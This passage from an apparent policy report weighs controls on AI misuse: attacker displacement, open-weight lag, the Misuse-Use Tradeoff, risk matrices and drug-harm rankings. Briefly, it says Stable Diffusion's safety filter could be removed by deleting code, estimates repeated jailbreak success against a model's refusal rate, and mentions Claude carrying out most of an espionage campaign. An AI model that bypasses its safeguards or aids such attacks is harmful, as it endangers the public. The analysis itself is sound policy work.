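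*Displacement* occurs when attackers respond to a control by switching to another method, target or supplier. The resulting harm is easy to count twice. Capability B in the previous section had a marginal risk of 800 units, because attackers without it would still cause a baseline of 200 units by other routes to the same outcome. That baseline already includes harm from a would-be poisoner who uses a textbook instead. The 160 units of displacement must therefore be harm that the baseline left out, such as a shooting by someone who had planned to use poison. If the baseline already includes every kind of harm, the marginal risk is 640 units, with no further subtraction for displacement.

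A filter that stopped only half of B's added harm would prevent 400 units, or 320 after displacement.

The table compares a grave risk that is hard to control with a smaller one that is easier to control, assuming the same rate of switching for both.

| Units a year | Graver risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Harm the control prevents | 500 (5%) | 800 (80%) |
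| Harm from attackers who switch | 100 | 160 |
| Legitimate use lost | 300 | 40 |
| Net gain | 100 | 600 |

Both controls are worth having, and a government with enough staff and money for both should adopt both. If it doesn't have enough for both, it should address the smaller risk first. The larger risk is still an excellent subject for research, as is any grave risk without a good control, because a control that stopped 20% of the larger risk with the same burden on honest users would bring a net gain of 1,300 units.

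### What blocked attackers do next

The classic evidence on displacement comes from research on terrorism. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly figures on international attacks from 1968 to 1988 to model how the numbers of different kinds of attack moved together and test whether six policies had changed them. Metal detectors in airports reduced skyjackings and diplomatic incidents, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. Fortifying embassies led to fewer sieges and more assassinations in the long run.

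The replacement can be more harmful than the original act. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concluded that terrorists who bypassed buildings and attacked people instead may have caused fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people. In the worked example, if the 40% who switched did 2.5 times as much harm as before, they would cancel out the whole 800 units.

Criminologists tend to find less displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit in a particular setting. They found displacement in 26% of their 574 observations. They found the opposite, a *diffusion of benefits*, in 27%, where crime also fell among targets the measure did not protect. When displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the original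 reduction in crime.

Terrorism research published since 1993 is also more mixed. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) studied groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed metal detectors. It found a complicated mixture of displacement and diffusion, and calls displacement "far from inevitable". *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) tested whether tighter security inside the United States after September 2001 had pushed attacks onto American targets abroad. The results did not support this.

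All of this evidence on terrorism is thin. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada, a government department, found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. It concluded that metal detectors reduce hijackings but may shift some attackers to other kinds of attack.

None of these studies involved AI, so applying them to AI misuse requires some guessing about motives. A pupil who makes a fake nude picture because an app makes it easy may do nothing if the app disappears, while a gang that makes its living from investment scams has a strong reason to find another tool. If these guesses are right, displacement would weaken controls on sexual imagery less than controls on fraud. That is a reason to act on sexual imagery, a harm that the companies' frameworks mostly leave out.

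#### Do states swap one weapon for another?

Displacement would matter most if blocking one weapon of mass destruction pushed attackers towards another. In 2014, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang looked for this among states by testing the popular idea that countries seek chemical and biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb" because they cannot get nuclear weapons. They found that states tend to pursue all three kinds of weapon together. But states that had acquired nuclear weapons seemed to lose interest in starting chemical or biological programmes, as the idea predicts.

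*The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) argues that the second result comes from a flaw in the comparison. The analysis excludes countries that already have chemical weapons, because they cannot begin to pursue them. Every nuclear state in the data already had chemical weapons when it acquired nuclear ones, so almost no nuclear states were left that could have started a chemical programme. The lack of new programmes among them therefore doesn't show whether they wanted chemical weapons. Horowitz and Narang also seem to have run their tests on an incomplete version of their own data.

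Poor Toulabi then repeated the tests with a new dataset covering 42 alleged chemical and 21 alleged biological programmes between 1946 and 2010. More than half of the countries often suspected of such programmes had never had one. In these tests, having nuclear weapons made no statistically significant difference to whether a state began a chemical or biological programme, but states with chemical weapons were more likely to later seek nuclear ones. Most of the programmes were small, with aims such as assassination or battlefield advantage. Only the American and Soviet biological programmes expressly aimed to cause as many casualties as nuclear weapons.

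This finding gives less reason to fear that blocking governments from getting nuclear weapons drives them to biological or chemical ones, but it doesn't rule that out. So few states have ever had these weapons that the estimates are imprecise, and the study could easily miss a modest effect. It also compares which weapons states possessed, not what they did after being blocked. It is weaker evidence still about a lone attacker, who has no army and may care little which weapon they use.

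### Switching to another AI model

AI misuse is also easy to displace, because an attacker refused by one chatbot can try another. Models with published weights are the hardest to restrict. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) points out that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

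A restriction on the leading closed models therefore works best until a downloadable model reaches the same level of dangerous capability. The time this takes is the *open-weight lag*. Suppose the control in the first example yields 640 units a year and costs 200 units to develop. If open models catch up after three months, it prevents 160 units and was not worth developing. It prevents 320 units if the lag is six months, and the full 640 if the lag is a year.

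These figures assume that every attacker switches to an equivalent model on the day it appears. In practice some won't hear about it or won't manage to run it, so a restriction keeps some value after the lag has passed. Anderljung and Hazell similarly argue that even if a few people get round a restriction by training their own models, reducing the number of people able to cause harm is still worthwhile.

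The lag also gives defenders time to act. Three months may be enough to repair software but far too little to develop a vaccine, so the same lag can justify a restriction in one field and be nearly useless in another.

#### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

OpenAI's framework allows for this kind of switching. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own under the conditions described in the previous section. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the baseline risk and limit how much its safeguards could reduce it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

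The logic is sound within limits. Suppose that 90% of the attackers OpenAI blocks could do equal harm with a rival's model. A safeguard that would prevent 800 units of harm if attackers had no alternative now prevents 80, while honest customers lose as much as before. Relaxing the safeguard might then be reasonable.

But each company can then blame the other, as described in the previous section, and a regulator who made both keep their safeguards could prevent all 800 units. The company invoking the clause also stands to gain customers by doing so. OpenAI promises to share information showing that its safeguards remain more protective than its rival's, which would let outsiders check part of the decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework containing the clause as the foundation of its approach.

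### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell call the conflict between stopping attackers and serving everyone else the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*. They estimate it by multiplying two ratios.

The Value Ratio compares what is at stake on each side:

(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

The Targetedness Ratio compares how hard the control hits each side:

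(share of misuses it catches ÷ share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake) × (average effect on a misuse it catches ÷ average effect on a use it catches)

A higher product means a stronger case for the control. (Their verbal definition of the second ratio is upside down, but the equation fits the rest of their argument.)

For example, suppose people make 10,000 legitimate requests to a model, each worth 1 unit, and 10 malicious ones, each causing 100 units of harm. The Value Ratio is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so the model does ten times as much good as harm. A filter blocks 80% of the malicious requests and 2% of the legitimate ones, and blocking a request removes all of its harm or value. The Targetedness Ratio is 80 ÷ 2 = 40, and the product of the two ratios is 4. The filter prevents 800 units of harm and destroys 200 units of legitimate value. If 160 units of the prevented harm return through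 displacement, the ratio of harm prevented to value lost falls to 3.2.

This filter is well worth having even though 200 of the 208 requests it blocks are legitimate, so complaints from honest users are weak evidence that a control is a mistake. Accuracy still matters a great deal, because if the filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate requests, it would destroy 1,000 units to save 800.

The ratio leaves out the fixed cost of building the filter and does not account for scale. A control that prevents 4 units of harm and costs 1 scores the same as one that prevents 4 million and costs 1 million. Anderljung and Hazell address scale separately, arguing that a very large harm justifies spending more to make a control precise.

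They also want the assessment of a control to include its effects on third parties. If companies deny academics access to the most advanced models, society becomes less able to find those models' flaws. But controls can also make a technology more useful to everyone. Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in filtering.

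### Where to intervene

An attacker has to get through several steps before anyone suffers, and a control can act at any of them. Anderljung and Hazell divide this *Misuse Chain* into three stages:

- Someone acquires the capabilities, both AI and non-AI, and carries out the misuse. Controls here include filters, checks on users, limits on computing power and screening of chemical orders.
- The misuse reaches its victims. Controls here reduce the harm, for instance by removing fake pictures from a platform or catching scam emails.
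- The harm has happened. Courts can punish the offender, officials can change the rules and victims can get compensation.

Later controls are usually better targeted because more of the facts are available. A chatbot asked how to break into a network cannot easily tell a criminal from someone hired to protect it. When police find stolen files on somebody's computer, there is much less doubt about which one they are dealing with. This is why societies mostly deal with crime by catching and punishing people rather than by restricting tools.

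The third stage can also improve the second. US law lets credit card holders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, so card companies bear much of the loss from fraud and have a reason to invest in security. A similar rule for AI-assisted scams would not require anyone to decide what a chatbot may write.

Restricting a capability makes more sense when controls at later stages do not work well enough, the harm is large, and the restriction has little effect on legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell join these conditions with "and" in their abstract, as if all three were required, but their discussion treats each as a factor that strengthens the case. The difference matters for a tool such as DeepNude, which removed the clothes from pictures of women. Anderljung and Hazell think such tools should not exist, because the harm outweighs any benefit, and they don't first ask whether platforms could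 remove the pictures. Chemicals with hardly any peaceful use are in Schedule 1 for the same reason.

They apply the conditions to three cases.

| Misuse | Prospects for later controls | Effect of restriction on legitimate use | Measures they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing toxins | Poor, since an attacker has too many possible targets | Small, if approved researchers can still get access | Access only through the developer's servers, with filters and logs, and screening of chemical orders |
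| Harmful fake images | Better, if platforms can detect them | Large, if filters judge the wording of requests | Invisible watermarks and detection tools that help platforms label or remove images |
| Personalised scam emails | Good, through email security | Large, because the messages resemble marketing | Scanning of incoming mail, and investigation of users who repeatedly make suspicious requests |

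A dangerous capability may need little equipment, as the toxin case shows. In 2021 two researchers altered a drug-discovery program to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It listed over 40,000 molecules in a few hours on a 2015 laptop, and some were predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built the program from public data and software, so restricting one company's version would not have stopped a capable chemist. Anderljung and Hazell accept this and conclude that controls on making the chemicals probably matter more than controls on the AI.

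Their judgements on images and email date from early 2023, when the tools for distinguishing misuse from legitimate use were crude. OpenAI's classifier at the time caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. Better classifiers would strengthen the case for restriction in every row, though least for scam emails.

### When defenders need the same capability

Cybersecurity is the hardest field in which to restrict a capability without hurting the people the restriction should protect, because defenders and attackers do the same work for different purposes. Somebody has to find a software flaw before it can be repaired, and showing that it can be exploited often persuades a busy company to act.

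OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In one test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. OpenAI began reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers. Astra's discovery was evidence that it was dangerous, but it also benefited everyone who uses Chrome.

OpenAI split access to the model. It released the model first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The standard version refuses advanced security tasks, including writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI initially let only a small group of testers use the model for those tasks, and planned to give more defenders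 access through a scheme called Daybreak Blue.

Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's own test attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors accounts, so the overall protection should be better than this estimate.

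OpenAI expected its checks to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a program uses the model directly, the task stops. The announcement gives no rate for these mistaken interruptions, so nobody outside the company can calculate the Targetedness Ratio, even with the refusal figure.

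Restriction is easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity, for three reasons. Most biological defences, such as vaccines, masks and outbreak surveillance, do not require anyone to build a more dangerous pathogen. The scientists who need sensitive help mostly work at institutions that a company can check, whereas the people who maintain important software include volunteers worldwide. And defenders cannot remove people's vulnerability to a pathogen by sending out an update, as they can with many software flaws. Anderljung and Hazell note that cybersecurity defenders who found and repaired every flaw could in theory become invulnerable, if perfect code is possible.

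The difference is one of degree, as the complaints about the select agent rules show. Researchers who work on treatments sometimes need to know how a pathogen causes disease or resists drugs. But a delay does less harm in biology if most defenders can keep working without the restricted capability.

In cybersecurity, giving defenders access first is a sensible compromise because it gives them time to fix software before open-weight models offer attackers an equivalent tool. The benefits depend on which defenders get access. A bank with a security department may qualify quickly, while a small hospital running the same vulnerable software has nobody to apply. The hospital benefits only if someone else finds the flaw, the supplier releases a fix and the hospital installs it.

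### Restriction or resilience

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for building resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think such restrictions are hard to enforce because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. Concentrating AI in a few companies also means that one breach or mistake could affect everybody. Because a model has so little information about the context of a request, they would put the main defences against misuse at later stages, such as in the systems that scan email.

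Displacement strengthens the case for resilience, because a better email scanner works whether a criminal wrote the message with a restricted model, an unrestricted one or none. The criminal therefore gains nothing by changing suppliers. Resilience also reduces the baseline harm, which no restriction on AI can prevent. With capability B, even a perfect restriction leaves the baseline of 200 units. A defence that halves the damage from every attack saves 500 units.

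The reply is that some attacks would destroy what a society needs to recover from them. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of nuclear weapons. Missile defences are unreliable and may make confrontation more likely, and retaliation risks a wider war, so governments try to limit who has the weapons. They reason similarly about chemical attacks, because nobody can protect every place where people gather. Resilience also has to be in place before an attack, and vaccine factories and hospital wards take years to build.

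Using both a restriction and a new defence seems sensible because they protect people in different periods. Suppose that a restriction prevents 640 units of harm a year but lasts only six months before open models catch up, while a defence takes a year to build and then halves a yearly harm of 1,000 units. Over two years, the restriction prevents 320 units and the defence prevents 500. But the restriction may make everyone feel safe, so that nobody builds the defence, and the six months would then be largely wasted.

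Resilience and restriction can also overlap. Requiring companies to screen orders for dangerous chemicals looks like resilience to an AI developer, because it works whichever model the customer used. But it also restricts the customer, with its own false alarms and delays.

On balance, resilience measures such as delaying suspicious payments and the FBI's Operation Level Up are a better response to fraud than controls on AI. An AI company can justify ranking fraud low in its framework only if someone funds those measures.

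### Should a risk have to be measurable?

Measurability is one of OpenAI's five criteria. If a rule requires safeguards above a certain level of danger, the company needs some way to tell when that level has been reached. Otherwise, it will decide by instinct and nobody will be able to check the decision.

Cyber capability suits this kind of rule because an attack on a test computer either works or fails. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, OpenAI worried that the model had seen the flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. A comparable test of biological capability can take months of laboratory work, and secrecy makes nuclear capability even harder to test.

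Requiring risks to be measurable can push a grave risk down the list, as it probably did with nuclear weapons at OpenAI, even though being hard to measure doesn't make an attack less likely or less deadly. The requirement can also favour the wrong part of a problem. For example, a company can count the flaws a model exploits much more easily than it can establish whether a hospital will install the fixes in time.

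OpenAI reduces the effect by assigning some unmeasured risks to its Research Categories, where it tries to develop tests. It also treats any single test result as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of a model. Both practices are reasonable, but research does not protect anyone while it is under way. A company could impose a fixed precaution for a risk that nobody can measure yet, without waiting for a threshold. This would affect few legitimate users in a case like detailed help in building a nuclear weapon, which OpenAI's models are already supposed to refuse. A fixed precaution would be a bad rule for persuasion, because one broad enough to work would also restrict teachers and charities.

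How easily a risk can be measured is a better guide to what kind of control to use than to which risks warrant one. The effects of the controls should also be measured. Anderljung and Hazell list estimates of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff for real filters among the research still to be done. A control's effect is clearly easier to estimate when the harm is already recorded. Police can compare fraud losses before and after a new measure, but nobody can count the pandemics that a biology filter prevented.

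Publishing more about the filters would help up to a point, but Anderljung and Hazell warn that detection often works best when attackers don't know the details. An independent auditor with access to a company's logs could estimate how many attacks and how many honest requests a filter stops, and publish both estimates without revealing how the filter works.

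## Scoring misuse risks against several criteria

The factors that affect control priority often conflict. Biological weapons could be far deadlier than fraud, but fraud already has victims. Combining the factors into a single ranking means deciding how far a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Three common ways of doing this can produce different rankings from the same judgements.

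### Three ways to combine factors

A *risk matrix* is a grid of likelihood against severity. The Business Services Organisation (2026), which supports Northern Ireland's health service, publishes a typical one. Staff score likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain) and consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), then multiply the two. A result of 1 to 3 is a low risk, 4 to 6 moderate, 8 to 12 high and 15 to 25 extreme. A rare catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5, a moderate risk, while a minor harm that is almost certain scores 5 × 2 = 10, a high one. Someone using this grid who considered an AI-assisted pandemic rare would rank it below everyday scams.

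*Multi-criteria decision analysis* can handle any number of factors. People score each option on every criterion, usually from 0 to 100, weight the criteria and add the results:

total score = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + … + (wₙ × sₙ)

Here s₁ is the option's score on criterion 1, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and n is the number of criteria. The weights add up to 1. A weight measures how much it matters to go from 0 to 100 on a criterion, so it depends on what those two numbers stand for. If 100 for severity means a million deaths, severity should get more weight than if it means a thousand.

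Some rules, such as the one OpenAI uses to choose its tracked categories, require a category to meet every criterion, so a very high score on one criterion cannot make up for missing the minimum on another. Such a rule determines which categories qualify but does not rank them.

### A worked example

The scores in this table are invented. Severity is how harmful the worst plausible attack would be, novelty is how much AI adds to what attackers could already do, and recorded harm is the harm observed so far.

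| Category | Severity | Novelty | Irreversibility | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 100 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Cyberattack | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Fraud | 20 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

If the four criteria each have a weight of 0.25, biological weapons get 62.5 points, cyberattack 60 and fraud 42.5. If recorded harm has a weight of 0.4 and the other criteria 0.2 each, biological weapons get 50, cyberattack 60 and fraud 54. Changing only the weights moves biological weapons from first place to last.

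The next table shows how the risks rank for every possible weight on recorded harm, with the remaining weight split equally among the other three criteria.

| Weight on recorded harm | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.28 | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Fraud |
| 0.28 to 0.375 | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Fraud |
| 0.375 to 0.48 | Cyberattack | Fraud | Biological weapons |
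| Above 0.48 | Fraud | Cyberattack | Biological weapons |

Equal weights are very close to the first of these boundaries. Raising the weight on recorded harm from 0.25 to 0.29 would change the top priority, and few people could justify choosing 0.25 over 0.29. Publishing a table like this, called a *sensitivity analysis*, shows readers which conclusions depend on the weights. In this example, cyberattack is never last, and fraud comes first only if recorded harm has nearly half the total weight.

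An all-conditions rule could require a risk to score at least 50 on each of severity, novelty and irreversibility to count as a priority. This would exclude fraud, which scores below 50 on all three. Biological weapons and cyberattack would qualify, but a minimum of 51 would leave no priorities, because biological weapons score exactly 50 for novelty and cyberattack exactly 50 for irreversibility. The rule needs no weights, but people can argue as much about where to set the minimum scores as about weights.

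A floor makes sense for a factor if a control would achieve nothing without it. Suppose a weapon scores 100 for severity and irreversibility, 0 for recorded harm, and 0 for novelty because attackers could make it equally well without AI. With equal weights, it gets 50 points and outranks fraud, although restricting AI would not prevent any attacks. A floor therefore makes sense for novelty, but not for recorded harm, where even a floor of 1 would exclude every catastrophe that has not happened yet.

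### Where risk matrices go wrong

Cox (2008) analyzed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, often less than 10%. A matrix can also give two very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller one higher.

One cause is the way the scales work. Suppose each step on either scale of the Northern Irish grid stands for a tenfold increase. A rare catastrophe, a possible moderate harm and an almost certain negligible harm then have the same expected harm. But they score 5, 9 and 5, so the moderate harm counts as a high risk and the other two as moderate risks.

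Matrices do worst when the severe hazards are also the rare ones, which is the usual pattern in AI misuse. Cox showed that they can then be "worse than useless", meaning less accurate than ranking at random. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains his argument with a four-cell grid. Suppose frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard with a frequency of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 is low on both scales, so the grid rates it a low risk, and its actual risk, frequency times severity, is 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.05 and a severity of 0.7 gets a medium rating, but its actual risk is only 0.035. In this example, every medium risk is smaller than every low one.

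Vatanpour and colleagues then tested the idea on 12 infections that Canadian patients could have caught from blood transfusions between 1987 and 1996. The more severe infections were much rarer, as the theory requires. Risks in the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000, but no infection rated low was actually a larger risk than one rated medium. Such reversals appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections based on a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that the practical problem was limited in this case, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

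This is only mildly reassuring about AI misuse. None of the infections reached the top two grades, probably because blood banks had already reduced the worst dangers, so the test could not show how a matrix handles a large, uncontrolled risk.

Some matrices also contain mistakes. According to *Risk management*, an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, most of the published matrices in one review had inconsistent colours. Some red cells, which mark unacceptable risks, stood for smaller risks than some yellow cells, which mark risks that need monitoring.

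### An expert ranking of AI-enabled crimes

In February 2019, 31 people from universities, business, police, defence and government met for two days at a workshop organised by University College London to rank crimes that AI might make possible over the following 15 years. Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *AI-enabled future crime*, report how they did it. Small groups wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it on a grid shaped like a bell curve, with room for one crime at each end and four in the middle. They filled in a separate grid for each of four criteria:

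- Harm to victims or society.
- Criminal profit, meaning how well the crime achieves its aim, whether that is money or terror.
- Achievability, meaning how feasible the crime is.
- Defeatability, for which, confusingly, a high score means that the crime is hard to stop.

The researchers averaged the groups' scores, put the four criteria on a common scale and combined them:

concern = the lower of (achievability + defeatability) and (harm + profit)

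Achievability plus defeatability represents the chance that the crime succeeds, and harm plus profit represents its impact. A crime that scores 2 on both sums gets 2 overall, while one that scores 3.5 and 0.5 gets 0.5, the lower of its two sums, although adding the sums would give both crimes 4. This resembles an all-conditions rule because a crime must be both likely to succeed and high in impact to rank high.

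Fake audio and video of real people ranked as the greatest concern. The top group also included driverless vehicles used as weapons, personalised phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. AI-driven cyberattacks were in the middle group. AI-assisted stalking ranked low because it harms one person at a time, though the researchers stressed that it is no less damaging to that person. The paper's abstract mentions 18 categories of crime, but the text describes 20, which is also the number given in University College London's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020).

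#### What has happened since

The panel was right to worry about impersonation and personalised deception. By March 2025, researchers, practitioners and policy experts at another British workshop could discuss real cases, some involving tens of millions of pounds in losses or thousands of criminal images, according to *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*. The investment scams that lead the FBI's AI figures also use fake endorsements by celebrities and executives. The panel put attacks with driverless vehicles in the same group, but there is no comparable record of them.

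Cyberattacks are probably a greater concern now than when the panel ranked them in the middle. The panel was unsure how achievable they were, and Claude has since carried out most of an espionage campaign. No new panel appears to have scored the same list, so these comparisons are informal.

The largest omission from the list of 20 crimes is fake sexual imagery. Biological weapons are also missing. A scoring method can rank only the options on its list, and changing the weights won't reveal that one is missing.

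#### Problems with the method

Each group had to spread the crimes across the bell-shaped grid, whether or not the crimes differed much in severity. The grid shows which crimes were ranked worse but not by how much, so it is unsuitable for comparing harms as different in scale as a pandemic and a scam.

Current events also influenced the scores. During the workshop, news broke of an AI text generator that its creators thought might be too dangerous to release, which reinforced the panel's view that AI-written fake news was highly achievable. Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge that worries of the time, such as electoral interference, helped shape the results, and that some of them may be temporary.

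The formula's treatment of defeatability is a bigger problem for anyone deciding which crimes to control first. Crimes that are hard to stop rank higher, although a control may achieve more against crimes that are easy to stop. The researchers recognise this and suggest looking for crimes that are both very harmful and easy to defeat. The same scores can therefore support two quite different lists, one ranking crimes by the threat they pose and the other by how much spending on controls would achieve.

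### Ranking drugs by harm

The best-known dispute about scoring harms for policy is over drugs. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) compared 20 drugs using multi-criteria decision analysis. Members of the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, including two invited specialists, met for a day and scored each drug on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to the user, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime. Harm to users made up 46% of the total weight, and harm to others made up 54%.

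Alcohol came first, ahead of heroin and crack cocaine. Tobacco scored 26, while GHB, a sedative that is illegal in Britain, scored 19. Nutt and colleagues concluded that Britain's legal classification of drugs poorly matched the harm they cause.

#### A ranking of harm is not a ranking of laws

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, replied that even a perfect harm ranking could not determine which drugs to ban, because a government chooses between policies while the ranking compares substances. If a government could make one drug's harms disappear, alcohol might be the right choice. But banning alcohol would not remove all its harms and could add new ones, such as the gang violence of American Prohibition, so someone who accepts that alcohol does the most harm can reasonably oppose a ban.

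The harm a drug does also depends on the law. Some harms, such as police costs and illegal laboratories, come from the drug's legal status rather than its chemistry. If a banned drug does less total harm than a legal one, the ban may be part of the reason. The same applies to AI misuse. A low count of chemical attacks may partly reflect decades of control, so a government that relaxed its rules because the count was low could make it rise.

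Decisions about different drugs also affect each other. In the 2010 scores, crack had 54 points and powder cocaine 27, so a rule that banned everything above 40 would ban crack but allow powder cocaine, which is easy to turn into crack. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it blocked whole cyberattacks but freely allowed each step that an attacker could combine into an attack.

*What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) identifies a related problem with working down a priority list until the money runs out. Suppose a government can afford two of three measures. Two are AI filters that would each prevent 200 units of harm, but there is a 50% chance that an equally capable open model appears and makes both fail. The third is a delay on suspicious payments, which has an independent 50% chance of preventing 180 units. A priority list ranks the two filters first. Together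 they prevent 200 units on average, but have a 50% chance of preventing nothing. One filter plus the payment delay prevents 190 units on average, with only a 25% chance of preventing nothing. Many governments would prefer that combination, but they cannot find it by scoring each measure separately.

#### Adding up harms of different kinds

Caulkins and colleagues also objected to the arithmetic, because Nutt's panel had scored harm to users per person and harm to others mostly for society as a whole. Tobacco and GHB each got 37 for harm to users, although Britain had 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users. Tobacco's overall score was therefore only about a third higher than GHB's, and few people would accept that as a comparison of the harm the two drugs do to the country.

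The worked example above has the same flaw. Its severity column describes a single attack, while its recorded harm column describes the total from all incidents. A better version would estimate both for the same period and population, or present them without adding them together.

Weighted sums also assume that a score on one criterion matters equally whatever the other scores are. Caulkins and colleagues challenge this with two extreme cases. A substance that caused dependence but no other harm would be like water, and one that was deadly but had no appeal would be like arsenic, which is not much of a drug problem. A drug that is both harmful and addictive is much worse than the sum of those two cases, so harm and addictiveness should be multiplied rather than added. Misuse risks often work the same way, because a deadly weapon that nobody can build adds no expected harm, and neither does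 an easily built weapon that hurts no one.

#### Is an imperfect score still useful?

Nutt answered that the model was imperfect but "good enough to be useful", according to Medical Xpress (2011). He pointed out that assigning a drug to a legal class already reduces its harms to a single point on a scale, so politicians are used to working with such estimates. This is a strong reply to anyone who would leave the decision to instinct, because ministers who refuse to publish weights still weigh harms against each other in a way that nobody can check.

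However, Nutt's reply defends scoring harm but does not show that the score should decide the law. Caulkins and colleagues suggest a table with a column for each kind of harm and no total. Each substance would have at least two rows, one for the present law and one projecting what would happen under a different law. For AI misuse, one row might show fraud today and another fraud if chatbots refused to write persuasive messages. The second row would show somewhat lower losses from fraud, but also a large loss of legitimate use. This table would be more useful than a ranking for decisions about controls, although the projected rows would be guesswork wherever nobody has measured what a control achieves.

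The drug scores are still used, sometimes with this caution. *Psychopharmacology of Methamphetamine in Relation to the United Kingdom Sentencing Guidance* (2026) cites them as evidence that methamphetamine is more harmful than amphetamine, but warns against using them as a sentencing table and notes that the weights are partly subjective.

### Counting the same thing twice

The choice of criteria can change a ranking as much as the choice of weights. Either side of the argument can get the ranking it wants by splitting the criterion it favours in two. If recorded harm in the worked example is split into money lost and number of victims, and each category gets the same score on both, there are five criteria with equal weights of 0.2. Biological weapons then get 50 points, cyberattack 60 and fraud 54, exactly as if recorded harm had a weight of 0.4. If irreversibility is split instead into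 "hard to repair" and "hard to stop", again with identical scores, the totals are 70, 58 and 38.

Overlap between criteria is usually accidental. The EU code's characteristics of systemic risk include harm that spreads too fast for a response, sets off other risks and is difficult to reverse. A pandemic has all three largely because infections multiply, so giving points for each would count the multiplication three times. The European Commission avoids this problem by not adding points. The CDC risked it by adding up scores for germs, since a disease that needs new drugs and better diagnosis tends to be deadly.

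One remedy is to describe risks without adding up scores. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies six risks along seven dimensions, including whether someone intends the harm and whether the effects spread to people outside the activity that causes it. These classifications are still open to dispute. Chin describes the reach of CBRN attacks as "internalized", meaning the harm mostly stays with those directly involved, which is hard to reconcile with an infectious disease. Another assessor could easily choose the opposite label, and in a weighted sum that choice might move a category from 0 to 100 on one criterion.

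Two criteria probably overlap enough to be merged if nobody can think of a realistic misuse category that would score high on one and low on the other.

### Who sets the weights

Expertise helps people score a risk, but gives them no special authority to decide how much each criterion should count. A virologist can estimate how many people an outbreak would kill, but has no special knowledge of how bad those deaths are compared with the abuse of a child. Nutt's panel decided that deaths a drug causes directly should count 80% as much as deaths it contributes to in other ways. Caulkins and colleagues point out that this is a judgement about values, and that the public has no reason to assume scientists' values match its own.

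Research on drug rankings gives some idea of how much the choice of panel matters. In Germany, 101 addiction specialists ranked drugs by harm for *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* (2020). Specialists in acute hospitals mostly agreed with those in rehabilitation hospitals. The German ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with a 2014 ranking by European experts (1 would be perfect agreement). The German specialists considered alcohol, nicotine and cannabis less harmful than the 2014 panel did, and crack and methamphetamine more harmful.

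Drug users and experts also agreed that heroin, cocaine and amphetamines belong in the most harmful group, according to *Differences between users’ and addiction medicine experts’ harm and benefit assessments* (2022). They differed more about benefits. Experts saw more benefit in methadone and prescription drugs than users did, and users placed no substance in the category of great harm and little benefit.

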